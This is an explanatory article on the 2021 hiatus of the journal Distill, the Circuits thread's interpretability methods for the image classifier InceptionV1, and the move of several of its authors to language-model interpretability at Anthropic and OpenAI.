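# The Distill hiatus and the move of circuits research from vision to language models

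## What were Distill and the circuits project?

Distill was an online, peer-reviewed machine learning journal, edited by volunteers, whose articles often contained interactive diagrams. It has been on hiatus since 2 July 2021. Between March 2020 and April 2021 it published the Circuits thread, a series of articles in which a small group of researchers, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, tried to work out how one image classifier arrives at its answers. This kind of work is now called mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations its weights and activations carry out.

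Around the time the journal paused, some of the thread's leading authors left OpenAI for Anthropic and began to study language models. Some of the tools they had built for image models then fell out of use. The tools may have stopped working on the newer models, or the people who maintained them may have moved on to other work. Deciding between these explanations requires some knowledge of what the tools did and what kind of network they were built for.

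### The journal

Chris Olah and Shan Carter, both then at Google Brain, formally launched the journal Distill on 20 March 2017. Its home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, gives 2016 as the start because Distill had operated informally for some months before then. Distill was an independent organization with support from OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research.

Carter and Olah (2017) explained in *Distill*, their announcement on Google's research blog, why they thought machine learning needed a new journal. The field had plenty of conferences and journals, but none specialized in visual and interactive explanation, and the formats of traditional ones could not accommodate it. As a result, people who did this work well got little academic credit. The founders planned a journal, prizes for clear work, and free tools for making interactive articles. Two OpenAI researchers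 took part from the beginning. Brockman and Karpathy (2017) wrote in OpenAI's post, also titled *Distill*, that Greg Brockman was helping to fund the prize and that Andrej Karpathy would sit on the steering committee.

Michael Nielsen, another member of that committee, wrote in an essay also titled *Distill* (Nielsen, 2017) that the ideal article would combine explanation, code, data and interactive graphics, so that a reader could change a model and test a hypothesis on the page. The first articles were expository. One let readers adjust the settings of t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and another showed the inner workings of a network that generates handwriting. Original research followed. Several articles came with notebooks, which are web pages where readers can run and change the code behind a diagram without installing anything.

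In August 2018, *Distill Update 2018* (Distill, 2018) reported that the journal had drawn more than a million unique readers and more than 2.9 million views with only 12 papers. Over 6,000 readers had opened the notebooks linked from articles, around 3% of those who had viewed those articles. The papers averaged 23 citations, which would have put Distill among the top 2% of indexed journals, although the editors conceded that a high average is easier to maintain with so few papers. The journal had a very small staff, and each article had a public GitHub repository where readers could follow the peer review and send in corrections.

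### Neurons, channels and three kinds of network

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron, one unit in a layer, multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function. In the network that the circuits researchers studied, this function is ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

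A convolutional network, the standard design for vision in the 2010s, applies the same small filters at every position of an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, one for each overlapping patch of the image, and this grid is called a channel. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) writes the activation in layer n, at position x, y, in channel z as layerₙ[x, y, z]. Circuits researchers usually say "neuron" to mean the filter itself, regardless of position, and so does the rest of this section.

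Their main subject was InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, the convolutional network that won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons in this sense, and its main layers are named mixed3a to mixed5b, or 3a to 5b for short. The label 4c:447 means channel 447 of layer mixed4c.

A transformer instead handles its input as a sequence of positions. Attention layers move information between positions, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. Today's large language models are transformers that take text as input. A vision transformer takes an image, cut into a sequence of patches.

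A language model differs from InceptionV1, a convolutional network, in both its architecture and its kind of input. If a tool works on InceptionV1 but fails on a language model, the failure alone does not show whether attention layers or text caused it. Testing the tool on a vision transformer separates the two possibilities, because a vision transformer has attention layers but can classify photographs into ImageNet's categories, just as a convolutional network can.

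### Feature visualization

Feature visualization uses optimization to find an input image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. Unlike training, it keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image. Because a network's activations are a differentiable function of its input, a program can calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the chosen activation. The program starts from random noise, changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats.

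Written as a formula, the task is to choose the image I that maximizes

a(I) − λR(I)

where a(I) is the activation of the chosen unit, R(I) is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of their pictures with a whole channel as the target, that is, the activation of one filter at all positions. A researcher can also target one neuron at one position, an entire layer, or an output class. For classes they got better pictures by maximizing the raw score, the logit, than by maximizing the final probability, since the easiest way to raise the probability of one class is often to make the other classes less likely.

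Without some constraint on the image, the method produces high-frequency noise that the unit responds to strongly but in which a person can recognize almost nothing. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert related these patterns to adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that make a classifier give wrong answers. They attributed the noise partly to layers that skip over positions or pool several into one, because these layers create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they did not claim to understand it fully.

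Restraint, or regularization, varies in strength. Directly penalizing high frequencies removes noise but also legitimate sharp edges. Searching only among the outputs of a second network that has learned to generate realistic pictures gives the most photographic results, but nobody can tell which network a given detail came from. The 2017 article relied mainly on two gentler methods.

The first is random transformation. Before each step, the program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotates it by up to 5 degrees either way, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and crops the padding. In effect, the program maximizes the average activation over many slightly altered versions of the image. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions has a low average activation, whereas a picture of a wheel remains recognizable after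 a small rotation.

The other device changes how the program stores the image. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, and so do the three colour channels. The program therefore describes the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies (its Fourier representation), scaled so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and converts the colours to axes that are uncorrelated in the training photographs. This representation can describe every image that pixels can, and the best image is still the same, but the direction of steepest improvement contains much less high-frequency noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran the process for 2,560 steps with Adam, a common optimization algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.05. They could not tell whether the change of representation only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images.

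These settings came from experiments on a convolutional network, and the method's principle does not require them. A poor picture from another kind of network may therefore mean that the method does not suit that network, or that nobody has yet found the right settings.

### Dataset examples and activation atlases

A simpler way to study a unit is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, called its dataset examples. Because photographs contain many things at once, a unit that responds to one of them will also seem to respond to whatever usually appears beside it. Everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the unit's activation, but the image may show only one of several things that would have done so.

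Researchers learned more from optimized images and dataset examples together than from either alone. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described a neuron in layer 4a whose optimized image seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. They then generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur texture in general. The dataset examples supported this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

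An activation atlas applies feature visualization to an entire layer. It grew out of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a Distill article of 2018, which had introduced a way of drawing the combination of neurons that fires at each spot in one photograph. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, extended this to a million photographs, as follows:

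1. Run one million ImageNet images through the network. For each image, pick one position at random, away from the edges, and record the activations of all the layer's channels there. This gives a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers each.
2. Use UMAP, an algorithm that reduces many dimensions to a few, to lay these lists out on a plane with similar ones close together.
3. Draw a grid over the plane and average the lists that fall in each cell.
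4. For each cell, optimize an image that reproduces the average. If v is the average and h is the list of activations that the current image produces, the program maximizes (h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ, which rewards pointing in the same direction as v more than it rewards sheer size.
5. Label each cell with the output class that it most supports, by a linear estimate of how those activations affect each class score.

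The atlas of layer 4c has animal heads in one corner, with fur, legs, ground, beaches and water below them, and lettering and people on the far side. Such a map can also be used to make predictions. In the layer just before the output, Carter and colleagues found a cell that supports "great white shark" and whose picture could be either a shark's mouth or the red stitching of a baseball. When they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to great white shark. They tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the answer changed to the intended class about two times in five, or about half the time when they could choose the best corner and size for the patch. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that computer-optimized attack patches work far more reliably. But people designed these patches by looking at the map, so the success rate is fair evidence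 that the map had captured something true about the network.

Carter and colleagues acknowledged several drawbacks of the atlas. It covers only activations that occur in the sample, takes minutes to hours to compute, and looks different depending on the settings of the layout algorithm. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers, and comparing the atlases of two slightly different models is not very informative. None of these drawbacks is specific to convolutional networks, and Carter and colleagues hoped for similar atlases of audio and text models.

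### The Circuits thread

The methods described so far show what units respond to, and the circuits project went on to study how the weights produce those responses. In its introduction to the thread, Distill proposed trying to understand every neuron in InceptionV1 along with its connections, reasoning that 10,000 neurons was a large number but manageable for a group. The editors invited short articles, with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields, and anyone could join the discussion in an open chat channel. The nine articles that appeared included a classification of every neuron in the first five layers, several studies of neurons that detect curves, and an explanation of why the last layer's weights form horizontal bands.

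The opening essay set out the programme. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims, which they described as speculative:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a given angle, and it corresponds to a direction: a single neuron or a weighted combination of neurons in one layer.
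- Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a group of features and the weights between them that together perform an identifiable computation.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. They named this universality.

To read a circuit from its weights, researchers start with the weights between two convolutional layers, which form a four-dimensional array indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Fixing one input channel and one output channel leaves a small grid, for example 5 by 5. A positive weight in the grid means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires at that position, and a negative weight means that the earlier neuron inhibits the later one. For two curve detectors of similar orientation in successive layers, the positive weights lie along a curve.

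The grid is hard to interpret without knowing what the two neurons respond to, which researchers study with older tools such as feature visualization. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compared the work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, with feature visualizations serving as automatic names for the variables. A researcher picks the later neuron, keeps the earlier neurons with the largest weights to it, and puts a feature visualization beside each.

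Researchers make two approximations here. InceptionV1 often compresses its channels into a narrow intermediate layer whose neurons are hard to interpret, so researchers multiply together the weights on either side of that layer and ignore the ReLU in between. This can mislead, because some neurons detect object boundaries by responding to a change between fine and coarse detail in either direction. In the multiplied weights the two cases cancel out, so fine detail appears to have no influence. Researchers also disregard small weights. Every neuron has a long tail of them, and Voss and colleagues admitted that they did not know how much those weights mattered.

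### The car detector

Two resources made this work easier for outsiders. In 2018, Google released Lucid, a code library for feature visualization, along with its notebooks. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced the release in a blog post also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. OpenAI Microscope, a website that opened in April 2020, has ready-made pictures of every significant layer and neuron in eight vision models. According to KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020), it paired each layer's features with related images from the training data.

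OpenAI's *Microscope*, which announced the website, gave an example of the kind of claim the site should help people check. A researcher might propose that 4c:447 is a car detector, and that the network builds it from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237, in the previous layer.

If that is right, the grid of weights from the wheel detector to the car detector should be positive in its lower part, and the grid from the window detector should be positive in its upper part. The weights do follow this pattern. Olah and colleagues described a car neuron in layer 4c that responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. Voss and colleagues treated the neuron's incoming weights at each position as a direction and ran feature visualization on it. The resulting pictures show windows above and wheels below.

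Weights of the right shape are only part of a proof. For curve detectors Olah and colleagues assembled seven kinds of evidence, which they offered as a general toolkit. Carried over to the car neuron, the toolkit would call for the following:

- Optimizing an image for 4c:447 yields something like a car.
- The photographs that activate it most show cars, and those that activate it moderately show partial or unusual cars. A run of unrelated objects would count against the claim.
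- Computer-rendered cars activate it, while wheels placed above windows do so much less.
- Turning the object gradually shifts the response to a neighbouring detector. Curve detectors come in families that cover all orientations, so the test suits them well; for cars it would need a family of neurons for different views.
- The incoming weights spell out a way of detecting cars, with no sign of a second, unrelated cause of firing.
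- Neurons in later layers that draw on it have something to do with cars.
- A person who sets the weights by hand, following the supposed recipe, gets a neuron that behaves like the original.

The last test is the hardest to pass by luck. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reported passing it for curves, with hand-made neurons that approximated the responses of InceptionV1's own curve neurons across a range of curve sizes and orientations. For the car neuron, an easier experiment of the same sort would be to set the weights from the wheel detector to zero, predict how much less the neuron will respond to cars, and then measure the drop. Olah and colleagues stressed that claims about circuits are falsifiable in this way. They also warned that some of their tests become laborious for complex features, which is one reason researchers fully tested curves and not cars.

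### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The sixth test concerns how later layers use the neuron. For the car detector, Olah and colleagues found that the network spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs. This is surprising because one would expect the next layer to contain a better car detector.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The standard example is 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cats' legs. Images optimized to activate it show whiskers, fur and shiny car bonnets as separate items, so it is not detecting a property they share. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to understanding circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that cannot be considered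 individually.

Olah and colleagues called what happens to the car feature superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, a later layer can still tell which was present. The car circuit is suggestive evidence for the hypothesis. The network has a clean car neuron in one layer and mixes the feature with others in the next, so it is hard to argue that the network simply couldn't separate cars from dogs.

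In 2020 the group had no way to unfold polysemantic neurons into pure features, though it hoped to find one. Researchers later took up the sparse autoencoder for this purpose. It is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. It learns the set by minimizing reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many directions at once. Each direction is a candidate feature, whether or not it lines up with any neuron. The method can be applied to activations from a convolutional network or a transformer, whether the network processes images or text.

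Universality had the least evidence of the three claims in the opening essay. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in AlexNet, VGG19, InceptionV1 and a residual network, and also in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal. Every architecture they named is convolutional, so the finding is not evidence about transformers, even those that classify the same photographs. They wrote that if universality turned out to be mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of models of particular importance to society and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

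## Why did Distill stop publishing in 2021?

Distill's editors stopped accepting articles because the unpaid work had worn them out and they had come to doubt that a journal helped the kind of writing they cared about. They explained this on 2 July 2021 in *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021), an essay drafted by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam.

The editors planned a one-year hiatus but warned that they might extend it indefinitely. They would handle papers under review as normal, still allow new articles in published threads, and might publish commentary in limited cases. Authors could keep using Distill's open-source page template and either publish the result themselves or send it to a venue such as VISxAI, a workshop on visual explanations of AI.

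The editors did not mention losing interest in vision models or planning to study language models, although some of the circuits authors were changing employers and subjects at about that time. The omission is weak evidence that these were not reasons for stopping, since people who close a project often keep their next plans to themselves. The editors did write that stopping would free their energy for new projects, but they didn't name any. The better evidence for their account is that they had described most of the same problems in August 2018, long before the departures from OpenAI.

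### The editors' workload

Most researchers lacked the design skills that a Distill article needed, so the editors helped with the design. In Distill's 2018 update, they estimated that this help could take 20 to 80 hours per article, on top of their regular research jobs. The editors had far more work than they could handle, and some authors got slow and indecisive reviews. The editors had also fallen behind on the Distill prize, which had drawn 59 submissions, some of them lecture series many hours long. They had no good way to judge these and had not yet made an award.

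Distill's editors tried to fix this in 2018. They stopped mentoring authors and planned to put more effort into help that could reach many people at once. They recruited Arvind Satyanarayan, from data visualization, as an editor and said they would look for more, eventually in other sciences too. From then on, according to Distill's submission guidelines, the journal considered only complete articles and judged them as they stood.

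In 2021 Distill's editors wrote that they had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. They had cut back since then, but every article still took considerable effort, probably because they had changed the procedure but kept the standard. Distill still required outstanding communication from every article, and it told authors in its guidelines to expect to spend 100 hours or more. When a good result arrived with poor diagrams, the editors could either reject it or help fix it, and people who loved good diagrams found it hard to reject a good result.

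They also thought a journal was a bad way to distribute help. Ideally, a mentor would choose a few people with similar interests and start early in a project, whereas an editor works with whoever submits, often too late to change the article's structure. Many authors did not realize how much work lay ahead.

Mentoring authors also conflicted with judging their articles. An editor might support an author for weeks and then have to decide whether to accept the article, which both found difficult. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered to make them co-authors. The editors thought this would have been fair, but a co-author cannot make an independent decision about the paper.

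The editors blamed the burnout on these conflicts and on unachievable goals. More than one volunteer had burned out, which suggested to them that the way Distill worked was partly to blame. They had never settled how much they owed to authors who submitted work, so they always felt they were falling short. Meanwhile, reviews became slower and more like those of an ordinary journal, and the editors were no longer sure their comments were worth the wait.

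### Articles by the editors

Distill published many articles by its own editors, and some critics took this as a sign of corruption. Olah or his co-founder Shan Carter is an author of 13 of the 30 items on Distill's front page, counting each thread as one item and leaving out the two editorial notices. The share was higher near the end. ML Anthology's *Distill 2021*, part of a catalogue of machine learning papers, lists ten papers for that year. Six are studies of vision models by the circuits group, and Olah is an author of all six.

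Distill barred editors from taking any part in reviewing their own papers, and an acting editor from outside handled them instead. If the journal published the paper, it also published the acting editor's name and the reviews. Suspicious readers could check these, but the suspicion remained. The editors wrote that they had held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would value.

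Distill's editors thought the articles they wrote themselves were among the best things about the journal, since few other people had the interest and skill to write them. They concluded that a structure that makes useful work look corrupt must be flawed. This complaint is about the journal format. Nobody objects when researchers publish articles on their own website, because they are not claiming that the articles were chosen impartially.

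### Did the journal win credit for its authors?

Distill's founders had expected that if a peer-reviewed journal published explanations and interactive articles, universities and employers would count them as academic work, and more people would produce them.

By 2021 the editors no longer believed that authors working in unusual formats needed a journal. They wrote that institutions open to such formats would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones remained unmoved even when a journal published it. They also thought that the main obstacle for authors was the amount of work and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required, rather than the lack of a venue.

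The editors offered no evidence for the first reason beyond their own impression. They named no institutions and gave no cases of a hiring or promotion committee that accepted or dismissed a Distill article. The journal's high citation average shows that researchers used the articles, but they might have cited them just as often had they appeared on personal websites. Separating the effect of the journal from that of the articles would require comparing similar articles published inside and outside it, and Distill published too few for that.

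The second reason has better support. An article that takes its authors 100 hours and its editors another 50 will be rare with or without a journal to publish it. In 2018, the editors attributed the journal's low output to a small pool of potential authors and editors.

This argument leaves out the work a journal does in selecting and collecting ideas, which readers valued. Good authors can write clearly anywhere, but they don't do that work for the field as a whole. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, a blog post about an article he had written with Olah, Greydanus (2020) said he often learned as much from one Distill paper as from ten conference papers. He thought researchers published too quickly, and that many papers were badly written, soon out of date or wrong. Distill helped by collecting the most important ideas in one place and leaving out the noise. Eighteen months later,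 Greydanus helped draft the essay that recommended self-publication for most articles.

### The case for self-publication

The editors expected most researchers to self-publish, either on separate websites or on what they called a "Distill Arxiv". The name refers to arXiv, where physicists and machine learning researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. The editors thought journal-like institutions would keep an important role in a few cases.

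Distill's editors granted that journal peer review can catch errors and false claims, save readers from weak papers, give junior researchers feedback, and make rival groups respond to each other's criticism. Hiding the names of authors and reviewers may also make the process fairer. But they doubted that journals were the best way to get these benefits. Most papers have an audience of a few researchers, and journals ask the same few to review them. It is also unclear how many errors reviewers catch.

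The editors also pointed to incentives. Authors have the most at stake in a journal's review but little control over it, and the reviewers and editors don't share their urgency. Authors who ask colleagues to comment on a draft can organize the review quickly, and the colleagues are trying to help someone they know. The editors had found that this informal review was often faster and more useful.

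In informal review, a colleague may hesitate to press a serious objection to a friend's work, and the author can ignore objections and publish anyway. Informal review works best for people who already know many experts, so the junior researchers whom the editors wanted to support may get little of it.

Distill's experience partly supports its editors' view that review should concentrate on important and controversial papers. The editors had noticed that reviewers put in far more effort when a paper mattered to the community and when others would see the review as a scientific contribution. They had also published a discussion of a disputed paper on adversarial examples, with six comments and responses from the original authors. But a journal organized that discussion, and it is less clear who would do so if every group published on its own website.

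The editors also considered neutrality, one of the benefits that Distill advertised. Most Distill articles had several authors, often from different institutions. On one author's blog, such an article might look like that person's work, and the others might feel less comfortable contributing. The editors proposed using Distill's template and free hosting on GitHub to give each article its own website, as the researcher David Ha and his collaborators had done with *World Models*. This solves the problem of credit but doesn't provide an independent reviewer. Ha was also an unusual case, because he had already co-written a Distill article with Carter and Olah. People without that experience would have to do the work that Distill's editors used to do for them.

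### Why the editors did not hand the journal over

The editors considered finding successors and decided against it. They wrote that much of Distill's value lay in "illustrating a weird and idiosyncratic vision", and they felt protective of it. They would rather preserve the journal as it was than let the quality of its editing decline. They remained open to changes in its structure and invited others to use the template.

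The editors also worried that a weakened Distill would do harm. Its existence might discourage someone else from starting a better journal. People discussing the future of scientific publishing often cited Distill as a model, which embarrassed editors who no longer believed in it. Others might copy its level of editorial effort, which even enthusiasts with few articles to handle could not sustain.

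These two positions are hard to reconcile. If Distill was taking up a place that others could have filled, the surest way to free it was to hand over the name, the readers and the library registrations. Pausing the journal left newcomers with the template but no reputation, and they could not know whether Distill would return. The editors had good reason to protect what they had made, but their decision kept anyone from finding out whether a different team could run it.

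### Journal form or unpaid labour?

One could accept almost everything in the essay and still blame the hiatus on staffing. On this view, Distill needed at least two full-time editors who shared its vision, because volunteers working in the evenings cannot recruit, train and supervise other people while maintaining an unusual standard. Handing articles to junior helpers would even have added work for the first few months, because someone would have had to teach them the founders' taste.

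At 80 hours each, the top of the editors' own range, the 12 papers published by August 2018 would have taken 960 hours to edit, or about half of one person's working year. The editors also spent time on rejected submissions, software and the prize, but this rough estimate suggests that a paid staff of two could easily have handled the published articles. The editors were volunteers with research jobs, so they did this work in the evenings and on weekends.

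Two editors could also have divided the conflicting roles, with one coaching the author and the other making the decision. Distill brought in acting editors when there was a conflict of interest, but in 2018 it was still finding them case by case through its steering committee. Paid staff would also have sped up reviews, which were slow because reviewers were exhausted.

More money would not have solved all of Distill's problems. Critics would still have disliked editors publishing in their own journal. If the editors were right about academic credit, conservative institutions would have ignored Distill even if it had been well staffed. Hiring would have been difficult too, because most people who can do both the science and the design would rather do their own research than manage a journal.

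On balance, unpaid labour explains more of the failure than the journal form does. It accounts for the slow reviews and most of the exhaustion, and the editors came close to saying this themselves when they wrote that effort and rare skills held authors back. Self-publication spares the editors that effort but leaves it with the authors. The editors' essay did not discuss paying anyone, so it did not explain why a funded journal would also have failed. Their case against the journal form is more convincing about their own articles than about anything else, and least convincing about workload.

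### What came after

After the editors announced the hiatus, Distill published two more articles that were probably already under review. Both were about graph neural networks, which work on data made of items and links, such as molecules or social networks. *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* (Daigavane, Ravindran and Aggarwal, 2021), published on 2 September, explained how to extend the filters of convolutional networks to such data. Its companion was *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks*, by Benjamin Sanchez-Lengeling and three co-authors. The Circuits thread was free to continue but added nothing after April 2021.

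Distill has not resumed publishing. The hiatus began as a one-year break, but the journal's home page describes it as indefinite and refers to Distill in the past tense. In mid-2026, the page listed nothing newer than the two graph articles, and the journal was not accepting submissions.

Other venues took over parts of Distill's role. VISxAI continued to accept interactive explanations, and in 2022 ICLR, a major machine learning conference, opened a track for peer-reviewed blog posts. Both follow a conference calendar. According to its *Information for Archivists & Librarians*, Distill published each article as soon as its review was finished, and later grouped articles into monthly issues only to suit library systems.

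The closest successor to the Circuits thread is the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website where Anthropic's interpretability researchers have published their work on language models since December 2021. They wrote there that interpretability research benefits greatly from interactive articles, and gave the activation atlas as a striking example. They would previously have submitted such articles to Distill, but it was on hiatus, so they followed Ha's example and made a website.

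According to this remark, the researchers would still have chosen Distill for their work on language models if it had been open. The journal covered machine learning in general, so a paper on transformers would have been in scope. Its closure therefore did not push them away from vision. Their interest in language models also gave them no reason to close it, except that new work leaves less time for volunteering.

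In 2018, Distill's editors worried that their high standards discouraged authors from sharing early results, but they did not change their policy. Publishing on its own site let Anthropic's team share such results, and the site regularly carries collections of short, unfinished reports. In the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, the team asked readers to treat these reports like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper".

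### From a neutral journal to a company's site

At Distill, an editor chose the outside reviewers and could reject the article. If a reader raised a serious objection after publication and the author did not address it, the journal could display the objection in the article's margin. A company that publishes its own research can ask for the same scrutiny, but nobody outside the company can require it. The short reports in the updates list editors who work at Anthropic.

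Anthropic has sometimes invited outside criticism. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) claimed that Anthropic's Claude models keep a small set of concepts in a kind of shared workspace that many parts of the network can use, and compared this to the global workspace theory of human consciousness. Anthropic requested and published comments from several experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had helped develop that theory.

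In their *External commentary*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues did much of what good reviewers do. The two neuroscientists discussed the paper with one of its authors over several rounds in May and June 2026, while the text was still changing. They objected that the paper had not shown that a concept either enters the workspace fully or stays out, as their theory predicts. The authors then added an analysis of ambiguous inputs, in which the early layers represented the ambiguity and the later ones quickly settled on a single reading.

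Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. He confirmed the main findings but was not convinced of every detail. Few journal reviewers rerun experiments, so Anthropic's arrangement may have produced better scrutiny than an ordinary review. But Anthropic chose the critics and could have published the paper regardless of their opinions.

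The loss of shared authorship is harder to measure. Anthropic's researchers wrote that their site might host collaborations with other institutions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), one of the site's major papers, lists Anthropic as the only affiliation for its 27 authors, who include Carter and Olah. The Circuits thread had also come mostly from one company, OpenAI, so the change was smaller for this group than it looks. It matters more to researchers at universities or rival companies. At Distill they could write for a publication that belonged to a working group of researchers and expect the same credit as the other authors, whereas on Anthropic's site they would be guests.

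Vision research lost a specialized outlet. Distill had published feature visualization, the activation atlas and the Circuits thread, and its editors had worked on the subject themselves. For roughly the first two years, the full-length articles on Anthropic's site covered transformers and small artificial models built to study superposition. The team returned to pictures in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), but it studied how a language model represents drawings given to it as text, either as SVG code, which describes shapes in words and numbers, or as ASCII art, which builds images from typed characters.

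Researchers who still worked on image classifiers could post preprints, submit to conferences or build a site with Distill's template. Distill might not have published much more vision work even if it had stayed open, because the circuits group had written six of the ten papers Distill published in 2021, and most of that work would have ended when the group changed subject.

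## Which researchers moved from vision to language models, and why?

Chris Olah and Shan Carter, two of the nine people who wrote the Circuits thread, went to Anthropic and published on language models there. Two others, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, stayed at OpenAI and also turned to language models. Anthropic's first paper on transformers had 25 authors, and Olah was the only one who had worked on the thread.

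Olah moved from vision to language models before Distill paused. He explained why in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. His main reason was that he thought large models were the most dangerous. He did not claim that the tools for vision had stopped working.

### The nine authors

The thread's introduction, *Thread*, by Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, lists everyone who took part and their affiliations. Seven of them worked at OpenAI, and Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim were at universities.

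| Author | During the thread | Afterwards | Later work on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | OpenAI | Anthropic | Yes, on interpretability |
| Shan Carter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Yes, on interpretability |
| Nick Cammarata | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes, on interpretability |
| Gabriel Goh | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes, on interpretability and on GPT-4 |
| Michael Petrov | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes, on GPT-4 |
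| Chelsea Voss | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes, on GPT-4 |
| Ludwig Schubert | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ben Egan | Mount Royal University | Unclear | Unclear |
| Swee Kiat Lim | Stanford University | Unclear | Unclear |

Olah describes himself on his website as a co-founder of Anthropic. Carter was on its interpretability team by April 2024, when he, Olah and three colleagues advertised jobs there in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper about following the steps of a language model's computation, has 27 authors, including both men, according to the references in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* by the interpretability company Goodfire.

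William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment team from 2021 to 2024, recalled in *William S's Shortform* that he had refined an idea of Cammarata's into a method that uses one language model to explain the features of another. OpenAI published such a method in 2023, in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for the neurons of the older GPT-2. Cammarata and Goh were both authors. Saunders later managed four people who studied language-model features in context. OpenAI's interpretability work, without Olah, had therefore also turned to language models.

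The work also passed to new people. Dan Mossing, a former neuroscientist who did not work on the Circuits thread, leads OpenAI's interpretability team, according to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

It is less clear what Petrov and Voss went on to study. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 lists both of them, along with Goh, among several hundred authors. They evidently helped build a language model, but the report doesn't show whether they also studied how it works. They are the most likely members of the thread to have left interpretability, though researchers at companies can work on a subject for years without publishing.

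There is even less evidence about Schubert, Egan and Lim. None of them co-wrote Anthropic's first transformer paper, *Circuit Tracing* or OpenAI's 2023 paper on neurons. They may have left the field or done unpublished work.

After Olah left, his former colleagues at OpenAI could have continued studying InceptionV1. They had the tools, most of the thread's authors and, until July 2021, a journal to publish in. They finished the articles that appeared up to April but added nothing to the thread after that. Olah's departure therefore cannot be the whole reason the study of InceptionV1 stopped, although losing the team's leader probably made it harder to continue.

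### The earlier move from Google to OpenAI

According to *Who is Chris Olah?*, a *Fortune* profile (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Olah joined Google Brain as an intern in 2015, became a research scientist there, and led OpenAI's interpretability team from 2018 to 2020. Carter was at Google Brain when he and Olah founded Distill, and he had also moved to OpenAI by the time the Circuits thread began in March 2020.

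They kept studying image classifiers after that move. At Google they had worked on feature visualization, and at OpenAI they applied it to InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier designed by Google researchers. OpenAI was also building language models and released GPT-2 in 2019. Olah's team could have studied that model but spent its time on InceptionV1.

Alexander Mordvintsev, who wrote the 2017 article on feature visualization with Olah and Schubert, stayed at Google and continued to work with images. His later Distill articles were about small networks that grow pictures and textures from simple local rules. This work aimed to generate images, whereas the circuits project tried to explain how a classifier recognizes them.

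### A mostly new team

Anthropic published its first study of transformers, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues), on 22 December 2021. One of its 25 authors had worked on the Circuits thread. The three listed as core research contributors, Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson, were new to the project.

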